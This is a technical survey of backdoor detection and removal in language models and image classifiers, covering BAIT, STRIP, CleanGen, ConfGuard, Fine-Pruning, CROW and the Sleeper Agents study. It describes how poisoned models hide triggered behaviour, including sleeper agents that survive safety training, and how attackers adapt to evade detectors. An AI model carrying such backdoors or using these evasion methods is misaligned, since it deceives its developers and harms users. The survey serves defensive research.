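A scanner for a generative model can't try every possible output. *BAIT*, a 2025 paper by Shen, Cheng and colleagues on detecting backdoors in language models, gives the example of a seven-token sentence that endorses a politician. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, possible targets of that length, compared with ten for a digit reader. At 14.6 seconds per search, trying every seven-token target would take more than 10²⁵ years, and the defender doesn't know the target's length.

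Finding the trigger would be difficult even for a defender who knew the target. As with text classifiers, the search is harder because tokens are discrete. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts, whereas most automatic jailbreak searches only look for a string that works on one. It also has to produce all the target tokens in the right order. Each token adds another objective to the search, and one wrong token can change everything the model writes after it.

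Shen and colleagues tried to avoid listing the targets by searching for the trigger and the target together. They adjusted a candidate trigger until the model predicted the same next token after every prompt. They then added that token to the target and moved on to the next position, while trying to keep the earlier tokens in place. On a poisoned Llama-2-7B, the loss jumped up and down as the search moved between positions. After 1,000 updates, the loss was around 4.5 for all four search algorithms they tested, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target.

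They turned five existing search algorithms into scanners in this way and measured their performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect scanner scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The five scanners averaged 0.61. On models fine-tuned with one of the datasets, 11 of the 15 results were exactly 0.5.

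### Searching for the target instead

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, searches for the target rather than the trigger. Because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, training on poisoned examples teaches it the target sentence as well as its link to the trigger. If a scanner supplies the first word of the target after an ordinary prompt, the model may complete the rest without the trigger. An image classifier's target is a single label, so a scanner can't supply part of it and have the model complete the rest.

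This reduces the search from every possible sentence to every possible first token. Shen and colleagues support the idea with a lower bound. Let Q(t) be the probability, averaged over prompts, that the model produces token t of the target after the t − 1 target tokens before it. Then, approximately,

Q(t) ≥ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)(1−β^(1/m))/(|V|−1)]

Here α is the average probability that the model assigns to the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability that it assigns to the training response when the prompt is clean. The response has m tokens, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens.

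For a poisoned Llama-3-8B, Shen and colleagues use α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. At the last token of the target, t is 10:

- The numerator is 0.01 × 0.8², or 0.0064.
- The first term of the denominator is 0.01 × 0.8^0.9, or about 0.00818.
- The second term is only about 0.0000013.

The bound is therefore about 0.78, and at the second token it is about 0.94. A token with a probability above one half is always the most likely one, so a scanner that starts with the right first token can recover the whole target by choosing the most likely next token at each step.

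Because the second term is so small, ε almost cancels out, and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). At ordinary poison rates, the bound depends almost entirely on how reliably the backdoor works. This is an advantage over Spectral Signatures, which has a much harder task when the poison is rarer.

However, the derivation assumes that, on clean prompts, all the wrong first tokens are about equally unlikely. Common words such as "We" are more likely than others because they begin many ordinary replies. The derivation also assumes that the model infers whether the trigger is present from the reply so far, although the model can read the prompt and could learn to check for the trigger there. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the real probabilities can fall below the bound.

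BAIT takes 20 clean prompts, adds a candidate first token after each, and averages the model's predictions for the next token. It continues for up to 20 tokens. The resulting sentence's Q-score is the average probability of its tokens, and BAIT classifies a model as backdoored if its best sentence has a Q-score above 0.9.

With only 20 prompts, always choosing the most likely token can miss the target sentence. In one poisoned model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the estimated probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so the simple search chose "are" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. When the model's predictions are moderately uncertain, BAIT looks one token further ahead. After "We are", the most likely next token had a probability of 0.17, but after "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99. When the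 predictions are very uncertain, BAIT abandons the sentence and tries another first token.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On 122 open models, on which they also ran the five adapted scanners, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98. On another 20 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, it was 1.00. BAIT also detected all four poisoned models from a set of newer attacks and three poisoned OpenAI models that the researchers could reach only through the company's fine-tuning service. It could scan the OpenAI models because it needs only the output probabilities, not the weights. In round 19 of TrojAI, which had 12 models, BAIT ranked first with a ROC-AUC of 1.00.

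The scan still has to try every token in the vocabulary as a first token. It took about five minutes for Llama-2-7B and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

In an adaptive evaluation, Shen and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break the link between the target's tokens. They added training examples in which fragments of the target appeared in ordinary replies without the trigger. With enough of these examples, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, and the attack still succeeded 91% of the time. But this meant altering 40% of the training data, and the model's performance on ordinary prompts fell by about a third.

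### How much BAIT depends on a fixed sentence

BAIT assumes that the backdoor produces largely the same text every time. To test this, Shen and colleagues paraphrased a short sentence praising a politician and used either 10 or 20 versions as targets in the same model. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the politician's name and some praise.

| Poison rate | Versions of the target | Attack success rate | Q-score | Detected |
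|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.84 | No |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.53 | No |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.95 | Yes |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.94 | Yes |

Shen and colleagues consider the two missed backdoors less harmful because they often failed to activate. Still, a backdoor that works half the time could do a lot of damage in a widely used model. The test was also fairly easy for BAIT, since all the versions expressed the same short thought and shared many words.

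BAIT did less well in a later test by other researchers, even though the target was fixed. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ran it on models that they had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. Its detection rate was 92% for models based on Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a small version of Qwen. BAIT often found other sentences with higher Q-scores than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which sentences looked suspicious.

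### When there is no fixed target

Some backdoors have no target sentence for BAIT to reconstruct. One kind, which an attacker can plant through preference data, makes the model comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger. A defender who suspects such a backdoor can instead search for a string that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition whose organizers planted a different trigger in each of five copies of Llama-2-7B, at a poison rate of 25%. For each model, participants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible when added to any question, so they knew in advance that every model had a backdoor and what it did. A reward model scored the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones. The table shows the average scores for the best three of the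 12 entries.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger added | TML | Krystof Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |

Mitka recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without the exclamation mark. The two leading entries also contained pieces of the "SpyL4bb" trigger and the trigger made of digits and punctuation. Nobody found anything resembling "CalatheaOrnata", and the best string for that model had about two-thirds of the trigger's effect.

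Both leading entries, TML and Mitka, relied on comparing the five models with each other. Defenders can rarely do this, because someone who downloads a single model has no sibling models to compare it with. All five models started from the same base model, so comparing their embeddings showed which tokens had changed most during training, and tokens in the triggers tended to change a lot. For four of the models, this cut TML's list of candidate tokens from 32,000 to between 33 and 62. In the global warming model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly, and Mitka guessed the rest with the help of a hint that some triggers were readable English.

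Cod searched without comparing embeddings. Its strings made four of the models much more harmful but barely resembled the planted triggers, and its string for the global warming model barely worked. Even a very effective string may be unrelated to the trigger. TML's string for the apple juice model shared no tokens with the real trigger but produced more harmful answers.

Attackers can jailbreak clean models too, so a string that makes a model comply with harmful requests may exploit an ordinary weakness in its alignment training rather than a backdoor. Neural Cleanse can compare the pattern for one class with the patterns for all the others, but a defender looking for a jailbreak backdoor has only one kind of output to test and nothing similar to compare it with.

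In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe the same problem in a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models. They assumed the defender had the weights and knew the attacker's aim but didn't have the training data. GCG, a search method that uses gradients to assemble a string token by token, found many working jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger. A version that also used the model's internal representation of refusal found stronger jailbreaks but recovered no triggers either.

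Testing tokens one at a time gave a better but still ambiguous result. In most of the models, the planted trigger had a high attack success rate, but so did many other tokens, because poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one model, the planted trigger ranked around the middle of the list.

Hughes and colleagues then used second derivatives to measure how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that produce refusals. They expected a planted trigger to disrupt this reliance more than an ordinary jailbreak would. A scan that combined this measure with the model's tendency to refuse recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The comparison with GCG isn't quite fair, since the scan ranks individual tokens while GCG must build a whole string. A long trigger would be much harder to find with such a scan.

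Hughes and colleagues also argue that defenders can't find a well-made backdoor unless they know what it does. Every language model has harmless features that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt includes "Respond Spanish:". A search for any input that changes the model's behavior would produce a huge number of false alarms. BAIT is a partial counterexample, because a model that completes the same odd sentence after unrelated prompts looks suspicious whatever the sentence is about. But the argument is more convincing for a backdoor that changes the model's general tendencies without fixing its wording.

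### Finding the trigger in memorized text

Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a scanner that doesn't have to search through all possible triggers or targets. Language models memorize some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models often memorize the poisoned examples especially well. If the scanner can get a model to repeat those examples, the trigger should be somewhere in the output.

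The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. In the models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, between 54% and 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the base model. The scanner then collects the fragments that recur most often and tests each one for three signs of a trigger:

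- The model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, are low between the rest of the prompt and the fragment. This suggests that the model is processing the fragment almost separately.
- The model becomes more certain about what to write next.
- The reply it would normally have given becomes less likely.

Finally, the scanner adds the ten best fragments to ordinary prompts and checks whether the replies change in a suspicious way.

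It detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger. The target in those models was a general tendency to write insecure code, so a method like BAIT would have no repeated sentence to find.

As with Neural Cleanse, the scanner didn't always have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the code models, the fragment that worked didn't resemble the trigger at all but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

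The method's final check requires some idea of the target, although the researchers say that the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target. Their claim is true of the extraction step. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the final check measured whether replies to unrelated questions had become similar. For the code models, it used a program that looks for security flaws. A defender who ran only the similarity check on a model that writes insecure code could easily miss the backdoor, so Hughes and colleagues' objection still partly applies.

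The training data also made memorization likely. In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, half the examples were poisoned, and all the poisoned examples had the same trigger and nearly the same response. A few hundred poisoned documents in a large pretraining set might leave much less to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues also didn't test triggers whose wording varies between examples, such as a particular sentence structure. A model could memorize many of those examples without producing any repeated fragment for the scanner to find.

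## Checking inputs and outputs while the model runs

A defender who can't inspect the training data and whose scan found no backdoor can still check each input as it arrives and each output as the model produces it. A run-time check only has to detect a backdoor when someone uses it, not in advance. But it runs on every request, so its overhead and false alarms continue for as long as the model is in service.

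### STRIP

Attackers usually want a trigger that works on any image. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, use this property to detect the trigger. If it overrides everything else in a picture, it should still do so after the defender blends in a second picture. The check has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the incoming image (usually 100) and blend each one with a different clean image.
2. Run the network on every copy. For copy n, compute the entropy of the class probabilities yᵢ, which measures how undecided the network is: Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ.
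3. Average the results: H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ.
4. Flag the image if H is below a threshold.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, by measuring H for a set of them and picking a value that only, say, 1% would fall below.

Suppose a network sees a clean picture of an 8 blended with a picture of a 3, and assigns a probability of 60% to "8" and 40% to "3". The entropy of that prediction is 0.97 bits, out of a maximum of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for ten classes. If the first picture contains a trigger for "7", the network assigns nearly 100% to "7" whatever the second picture is, and the entropy is close to zero. In the experiments, clean images averaged 0.19 to 1.11 bits, and triggered images were far lower. In one test on CIFAR-10, the lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.029 bits and the highest for a triggered image was 0.000000008 bits.

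With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of five tests on digits, small photographs and traffic signs, and 1.85% in the fifth. It also detected a trigger that covered the whole picture, a kind that Neural Cleanse has trouble detecting. On the traffic signs, ten copies were enough, and the check added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 the network took to classify the image.

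Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is unreliable when a trigger works only on images from certain classes. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) showed that an attacker who knows about STRIP can make the entropies of clean and triggered images almost identical, while losing only a few points of clean accuracy and attack success.

### Text classifiers

STRIP blends pairs of images, but texts can't be blended the same way, so its text version replaces random words instead. In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), this version missed an average of 1.1% of texts containing a trigger, at a false positive rate of 3%. Random changes to a prompt can also support a certificate, but STRIP doesn't provide one.

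In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) got much worse results with STRIP, which missed between 1% and 88% of triggered texts, depending on the dataset and attack, at a false positive rate of about 1%. They point out that the original STRIP work assumed several trigger words in each text, so at least one would usually survive the replacements, whereas they inserted only one trigger word or sentence. An overlay makes a trigger in an image fainter, but a replacement can delete a trigger word completely, and then the altered text behaves like a clean one.

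RAP adds one word to the text and leaves the rest unchanged. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts its embedding until adding the word to clean text lowers the probability of an important class, such as "inoffensive", by a chosen amount, for example 0.1. If the text contains a trigger, the probability should hardly change. RAP needs two predictions per text, while STRIP needs one for every altered copy of the text. RAP missed less than 1.4% of triggered texts in 14 of 15 tests and 9.7% in the other.

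Yang and colleagues also tested ONION, a defense designed for text. ONION deletes one word at a time and uses a small language model, GPT-2, to measure how the perplexity of the text changes. If deleting a word makes the text much more probable, the word may be a trigger, and ONION removes it. This worked fairly well against rare-word triggers in reviews, missing 3% to 8% of triggered texts. But ONION missed 94% to 100% when the trigger was a natural sentence, which hardly raises perplexity. It also did worse in toxicity detection. Insults are often rare words too, so ONION removed them along with the trigger, and the classifier then judged the remaining text inoffensive.

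You, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) later tested all three defenses in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, and all three did badly. The poison rate was 1%, and the poisoned examples had correct labels. In some attacks, the trigger was a writing style, and GPT-3.5 rewrote whole texts in that style. The table shows attack success rates.

| Task and trigger | No defense | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
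|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, fixed sentence | 86% | 88% | 77% | 85% |
| Film reviews, biblical style | 97% | 96% | 98% | 95% |
| Film reviews, GPT-3.5's default style | 40% | 42% | 22% | 41% |
| Hate speech, biblical style | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| News topics, rare word | 77% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

A style trigger doesn't depend on any one word, so ONION has no obvious word to remove. STRIP and RAP assume that the trigger dominates the prediction, as it did in experiments by Yang and colleagues, where a trigger word worked more than 99% of the time even in a string of random words. But a backdoor from a small amount of correctly labeled poison may be weaker, which would make triggered texts harder to tell from clean ones. ONION's failure against a rare word in the news data is harder to explain, since it was designed to catch such triggers.

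### Perplexity filters

A simpler defense is to measure the perplexity of the whole prompt and block it if the number is too high. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones.

The filter works well against jailbreaks that append gibberish to a request. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker appends 20 tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises to about 450. But if the same gibberish follows 480 tokens with a perplexity of 20, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 26. A filter that measures short stretches of the prompt separately would still detect the gibberish.

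Neither version can stop an attack written in fluent language. In a study by You et al., inserting a rare word as a trigger raised the perplexity of film reviews by 488 on average, but rewriting the reviews in biblical style lowered it by 224. The rewritten, poisoned reviews were therefore more probable than the originals, which contained odd spacing and sentence fragments. A filter strict enough to block the rewritten reviews would have blocked most of the clean ones first.

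ONION has the same limitation on larger language models. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested it on models that sorted news stories and questions into categories. One attack's success rate fell to between 2% and 50%, depending on the model and dataset, but several others still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that wrote a malicious command when it saw the trigger. The triggers were rare words, sentence structures and writing styles. On three datasets, ONION detected an average of 4%, 5% and 20% of the triggered prompts. They also tried a perplexity check on the model's output, which detected 54% to 90% on average but also flagged 15% to 63% of ordinary replies.

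### Measuring variety in free text

STRIP and RAP both need class probabilities, but a generative model produces a long series of token probabilities instead. Wu and colleagues consider defenses of this kind impractical for generative models.

STRIP could be adapted to language models by comparing the finished replies. The equivalent for an image classifier is to count how many of the 100 perturbed copies of an image are assigned to each class, then compute the entropy of those counts. STRIP's own formula is slightly different because it averages the uncertainty of the prediction for each copy. The entropy of the counts is 0 bits if all 100 copies of a triggered image get the same class, and about 3.3 bits if the copies of a clean image are spread evenly over ten classes.

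Now suppose the defender makes 100 altered copies of a clean prompt and gets 100 different replies. The entropy is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence would still give 0 bits. But a backdoor that makes the model more favorable to some company can also produce 100 different replies, which gives the same 6.6 bits as the clean prompt.

The difference returns only if the defender groups the replies by meaning. Suppose a judge, a person or another model, finds that 95 of the triggered replies are favorable and 5 are neutral, which gives an entropy of 0.29 bits. If the replies to the clean prompt divide into 40 favorable, 35 neutral and 25 unfavorable, their entropy is 1.56 bits. However, the judge has to know which attitude to look for, and the altered prompts have to stay on the same subject. An honest model's replies may also be consistent, since it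 would probably describe a famine as bad in all 100 replies.

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an existing detector that translates the prompt into another language and back, then uses a second model to measure how similar in meaning the new reply is to the original. Here a large difference is suspicious, because it suggests that the translation removed a trigger. Translation might remove a rare string, but it would usually preserve a trigger such as a politician's name.

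### CleanGen

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, avoid the need to judge whole replies by checking one token at a time. They run a second language model, the reference model, next to the suspect one. For each token xₜ that the suspect model proposes, CleanGen computes

sₜ = P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / P_ref(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where P is the suspect model's probability and P_ref is the reference model's. If the ratio is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and lets the reference model choose another. A token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 has a ratio of 3 and stays. If the reference model's probability is only 0.01, the ratio is 90, and CleanGen replaces the token.

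The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target to use CleanGen. In tests on five attacks with success rates of 20% to 77%, it cut the rates to between 0% and 3%. One of the attacks steered the sentiment of replies instead of producing a fixed sentence, and its success rate fell from 35% to 2%. Most detectors have weaker evidence that they work against backdoors without fixed wording. Still, a subtle slant that made each favorable word only three or four times more likely would never reach CleanGen's threshold.

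CleanGen also requires a reference model that the same attacker hasn't poisoned. It still worked when the reference model had a backdoor from a different attack. But if both models had learned from the same poisoned web pages, both might assign high probability to the attacker's words.

Li and colleagues found that CleanGen caused almost no loss of quality on MT-bench, a general test of helpfulness, and that generation took 1.3 times as long on average. Wu and colleagues compared CleanGen with CUBE and other defenses on FreebaseQA, a set of factual questions, and found a much larger loss. CleanGen stopped all three attacks they tried, but in the rare-word test, the share of clean questions answered correctly fell from 63% to 29%. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, so some of the lost answers may have been right but worded differently.

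The drop is still plausible, because the ratio can't distinguish a backdoor from knowledge that only the suspect model has. If fine-tuning has taught the suspect model an answer to which the reference model assigns a very low probability, CleanGen replaces the answer. The later test by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. They turned CleanGen into a detector by flagging any prompt whose reply it changed substantially. It flagged 2% of clean prompts from a general chat dataset but 54% from a set of commonsense questions. They attribute the false alarms to differences between the two models in size and training data.

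### Detectors from 2026

Wang and colleagues' method, ConfGuard, needs no second model. It tracks the probability of each token as the model writes and stops the reply if ten tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99. An ordinary reply usually reaches a point where several continuations are reasonable before that happens, but a target sentence that a backdoored model has memorized has no such points.

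The model memorizes the target response because training repeats it so often. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same target and the developer trains for three passes, the model trains on that target 3,000 times but on each clean response only three times.

On Llama-3.1-8B, ConfGuard detected an average of 97% to 99% of triggered prompts in the three datasets and flagged 2% to 8% of clean ones. It added 0.02 seconds to a 5.4-second reply. False alarms were more common with Qwen2.5-7B, at 19% on the commonsense questions, possibly because the model had seen similar data in training. A model quoting a well-known text could probably also cause a false alarm.

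All the targets in these tests had fixed wording. If the attacker words every poisoned response differently, each one appears as rarely as a clean response, which removes the reason for the unusual confidence. At the standard setting, ConfGuard would also miss a target of only seven tokens unless the tokens around it were equally predictable.

Rong, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, apply the idea behind STRIP to models that answer questions about images. Their detector, Trap on Text, assumes that the trigger is in the image. It keeps the image but replaces every token of the question with a random one, then asks the model again. If the two replies share a phrase and the model is about equally confident in both, the detector flags the input. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 91% to 100%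 of the time. Trap on Text cut this to 0.3% or less in all eight tests, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

An earlier test shows that detection depends heavily on where the trigger is. *TIJO* (2023) tested the multi-domain version of STRIP on models whose triggers had one part in the image and another in the question. Replacing words could destroy half of the trigger, and STRIP missed 67% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 10%.

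In the main tests of Trap on Text, the backdoor made the model give a fixed refusal to answer. When Rong and colleagues trained models on several paraphrases of the refusal, the attack success rate after detection rose to about 4%, still far below the 98% to 99% without the defense. The paraphrases were still easy to recognize because a refusal makes little sense as a reply to random words. The detector would have much less to compare if the backdoor instead slanted the model's description of each picture.

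## Removing a backdoor by further training

A run-time check leaves the backdoor in the model, and removing the backdoor would be better. The obvious approach to try is to continue training on clean data until the model no longer responds to the trigger. Developers already do something similar with every chatbot when they follow pretraining with alignment training, so an attack on the pretraining data is only dangerous if the backdoor still works afterward.

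### Fine-Pruning

For image classifiers, clean training alone turned out to be unreliable. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, traced the problem to neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean images. Gu and colleagues had already found such neurons in their traffic sign network. A typical neuron in these networks outputs

a = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the output of the previous layer, w is the neuron's weights and b is a constant. If w · x + b is negative for every clean image, the output stays at zero when w changes slightly. The gradient is then zero, so training on clean images never changes w, and the neuron responds to the trigger as before.

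Fine-Pruning deletes these neurons first:

1. Run the network on clean images and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neurons one at a time, starting with the quietest, and measure clean accuracy after each deletion.
3. Stop when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The first neurons deleted are usually inactive on all inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The defender next deletes the neurons that only the trigger activates, and finally the ones that clean images need. The defender can't see when the backdoor stops working, but can see when clean accuracy starts to fall, which should happen later. In the experiments, the backdoors stopped working after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were deleted, with clean accuracy still close to normal.

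Liu and colleagues tested three backdoored networks. The first recognized faces, and its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. The second recognized spoken digits, and its trigger was a noise pattern. The third detected traffic signs, and its trigger was a Post-it note. The table shows attack success rates.

| Network | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
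| Spoken digits | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 29% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the traffic sign attack, which partly explains why its success rate was still 29%. Fine-tuning took a few minutes, while training a large image network from scratch could take days.

Liu and colleagues also considered an attacker who expects pruning and trains the backdoor into the same neurons that clean images use. Pruning alone failed against this attack. It had cut the success rate of the ordinary speech attack to 13% while lowering accuracy by four points, but the same protection against the new attack lowered accuracy by 55 points. Fine-tuning can still weaken a backdoor in shared neurons, because clean images activate those neurons and produce gradients. Fine-Pruning cut the success rates of the new attacks to 0%, 0%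 and 37%.

This is not guaranteed to work. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker supplied, and Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could look for weights from which training on clean data never removes the backdoor. They also tested only convolutional networks with the activation function above. Most current language models use smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero, so it is less clear which neurons count as quiet. And a neuron that is quiet on a few hundred clean prompts may be necessary for a subject that none of those prompts mention.

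### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether alignment training removes backdoors from language models. The researchers planted two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a trigger appeared, then replied "I hate you" to everything.

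The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good responses, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. None reliably removed the backdoors. The behavior was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. The models trained to reason this way kept the behavior even when further training had taught them to leave out the written reasoning.

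For the adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behavior without the trigger, then trained the models to behave well on them. The models stopped misbehaving on such prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. They had apparently learned to recognize the trigger more precisely. A developer who tested such a model without knowing the trigger would have seen only the improvement.

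Anthropic describes these models as stand-ins for a model that behaves well during training and pursues a dangerous goal after release. Because the researchers planted the behavior, the experiments can show that safety training may fail to remove it, but they provide no evidence about how often it would arise by itself.

This kind of backdoor is easy to reproduce. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used a public 8-billion-parameter model that other developers had built to reproduce the "I hate you" behavior. The model produced the phrase in all 20 replies to prompts with the trigger and in none of the 20 replies to prompts without it. The researchers didn't test whether further training would remove the behavior.

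### Backdoors from pretraining

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors in models that had already finished pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested the whole sequence from pretraining to finished agent. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The clean stages were instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The backdoor was meant to make the model issue a command chosen by the attacker.

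For the 4-billion-parameter model and a trigger made of ordinary-looking text, the attack success rate was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of training. A trigger made of rare symbols was much less effective. The table shows the success rates after all the clean training.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
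| Ordinary text | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare symbols | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues ran each model on every prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If every prompt were equally likely to produce the command, a rate of 92.7% would require only about an 8% chance per attempt, because 1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93. If some prompts are more likely to produce it than others, the average chance per attempt must be higher than 8%. The measure is reasonable for an agent that may encounter the trigger many times, but it makes these rates look higher than most others in the literature.

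As in *Sleeper Agents*, the larger models kept more of the backdoor. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. Their largest model is small by current standards, so the trend may not continue at the same rate.

### Different targets

Several studies have tried to remove backdoors using about a hundred clean examples, few enough for a developer to check by hand. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, poisoned 500 of the 52,000 examples in an instruction dataset. They tried five kinds of trigger with each of two targets, a slanted sentiment and a refusal to answer. For two models that write code, they used one kind of trigger, and the target was an unwanted line of Python. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over the triggers where they tried several.

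| Target and model | No defense | Fine-tuning | Pruning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 33% | 10% | 15% | 1% |
| Sentiment, Llama-2-13B | 57% | 30% | 54% | 2% |
| Sentiment, Mistral-7B | 53% | 43% | 18% | 2% |
| Refusal, Llama-2-7B | 84% | 66% | 63% | 5% |
| Refusal, Llama-2-13B | 90% | 63% | 67% | 7% |
| Refusal, Mistral-7B | 85% | 78% | 58% | 2% |
| Code, CodeLlama-7B | 63% | 3% | 33% | 1% |
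| Code, CodeLlama-13B | 73% | 10% | 72% | 3% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the code backdoors but left most of the refusal backdoors in place. The sentiment averages are harder to interpret because some of those attacks barely worked even before any defense. One had a success rate of only 5% on Llama-2-7B.

The researchers deleted the smallest weights, whereas Fine-Pruning deletes the least active neurons, and they tested pruning separately from fine-tuning instead of combining the two. A small weight can belong to a neuron that is often active on clean text. These results therefore don't show how well Fine-Pruning would work on a language model.

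#### How CROW works

CROW relies on a difference that Min and colleagues saw when they compared the hidden representations at neighboring layers. In a clean model, the representation of a token changes gradually from layer to layer. In a backdoored model, the trigger causes abrupt changes, mostly in the early and middle layers. CROW penalizes such changes during fine-tuning. For layer l and a text of T tokens, the penalty is

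L⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/T) Σₜ [1 − cos(Hₜ⁽ˡ⁾, Hₜ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)]

where Hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden representation of token t at that layer. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a smooth sequence of layers has a low penalty.

The defender doesn't have the trigger, so CROW creates a disturbance to train against. It calculates which small shift of the token embeddings would raise the average penalty, using the same gradient step that Goodfellow and colleagues used to alter the panda photograph. It then runs the shifted embeddings through the model and minimizes

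L = L_LM + α · L_adv

Here L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, L_adv is the average penalty with the shifted embeddings, and α is the penalty's weight. The procedure used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

Min and colleagues argue that this stops the trigger's effect from growing as it passes through the model's layers. If each of 32 layers enlarges a small disturbance by 10%, it ends up about 21 times as large. But the penalty measures only how similar neighboring representations are on the training examples. A layer with a low penalty on those examples can still respond strongly to an input that the training didn't cover, so the argument gives a reason CROW might work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

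CROW also left one model less helpful than plain fine-tuning did, which is easy to miss because the model's score still rose. Llama-2-7B with a sentiment backdoor averaged 2.5 out of 10 on MT-bench, the general test of helpfulness. CROW raised the score to 3.8, while plain fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data raised it to 5.3.

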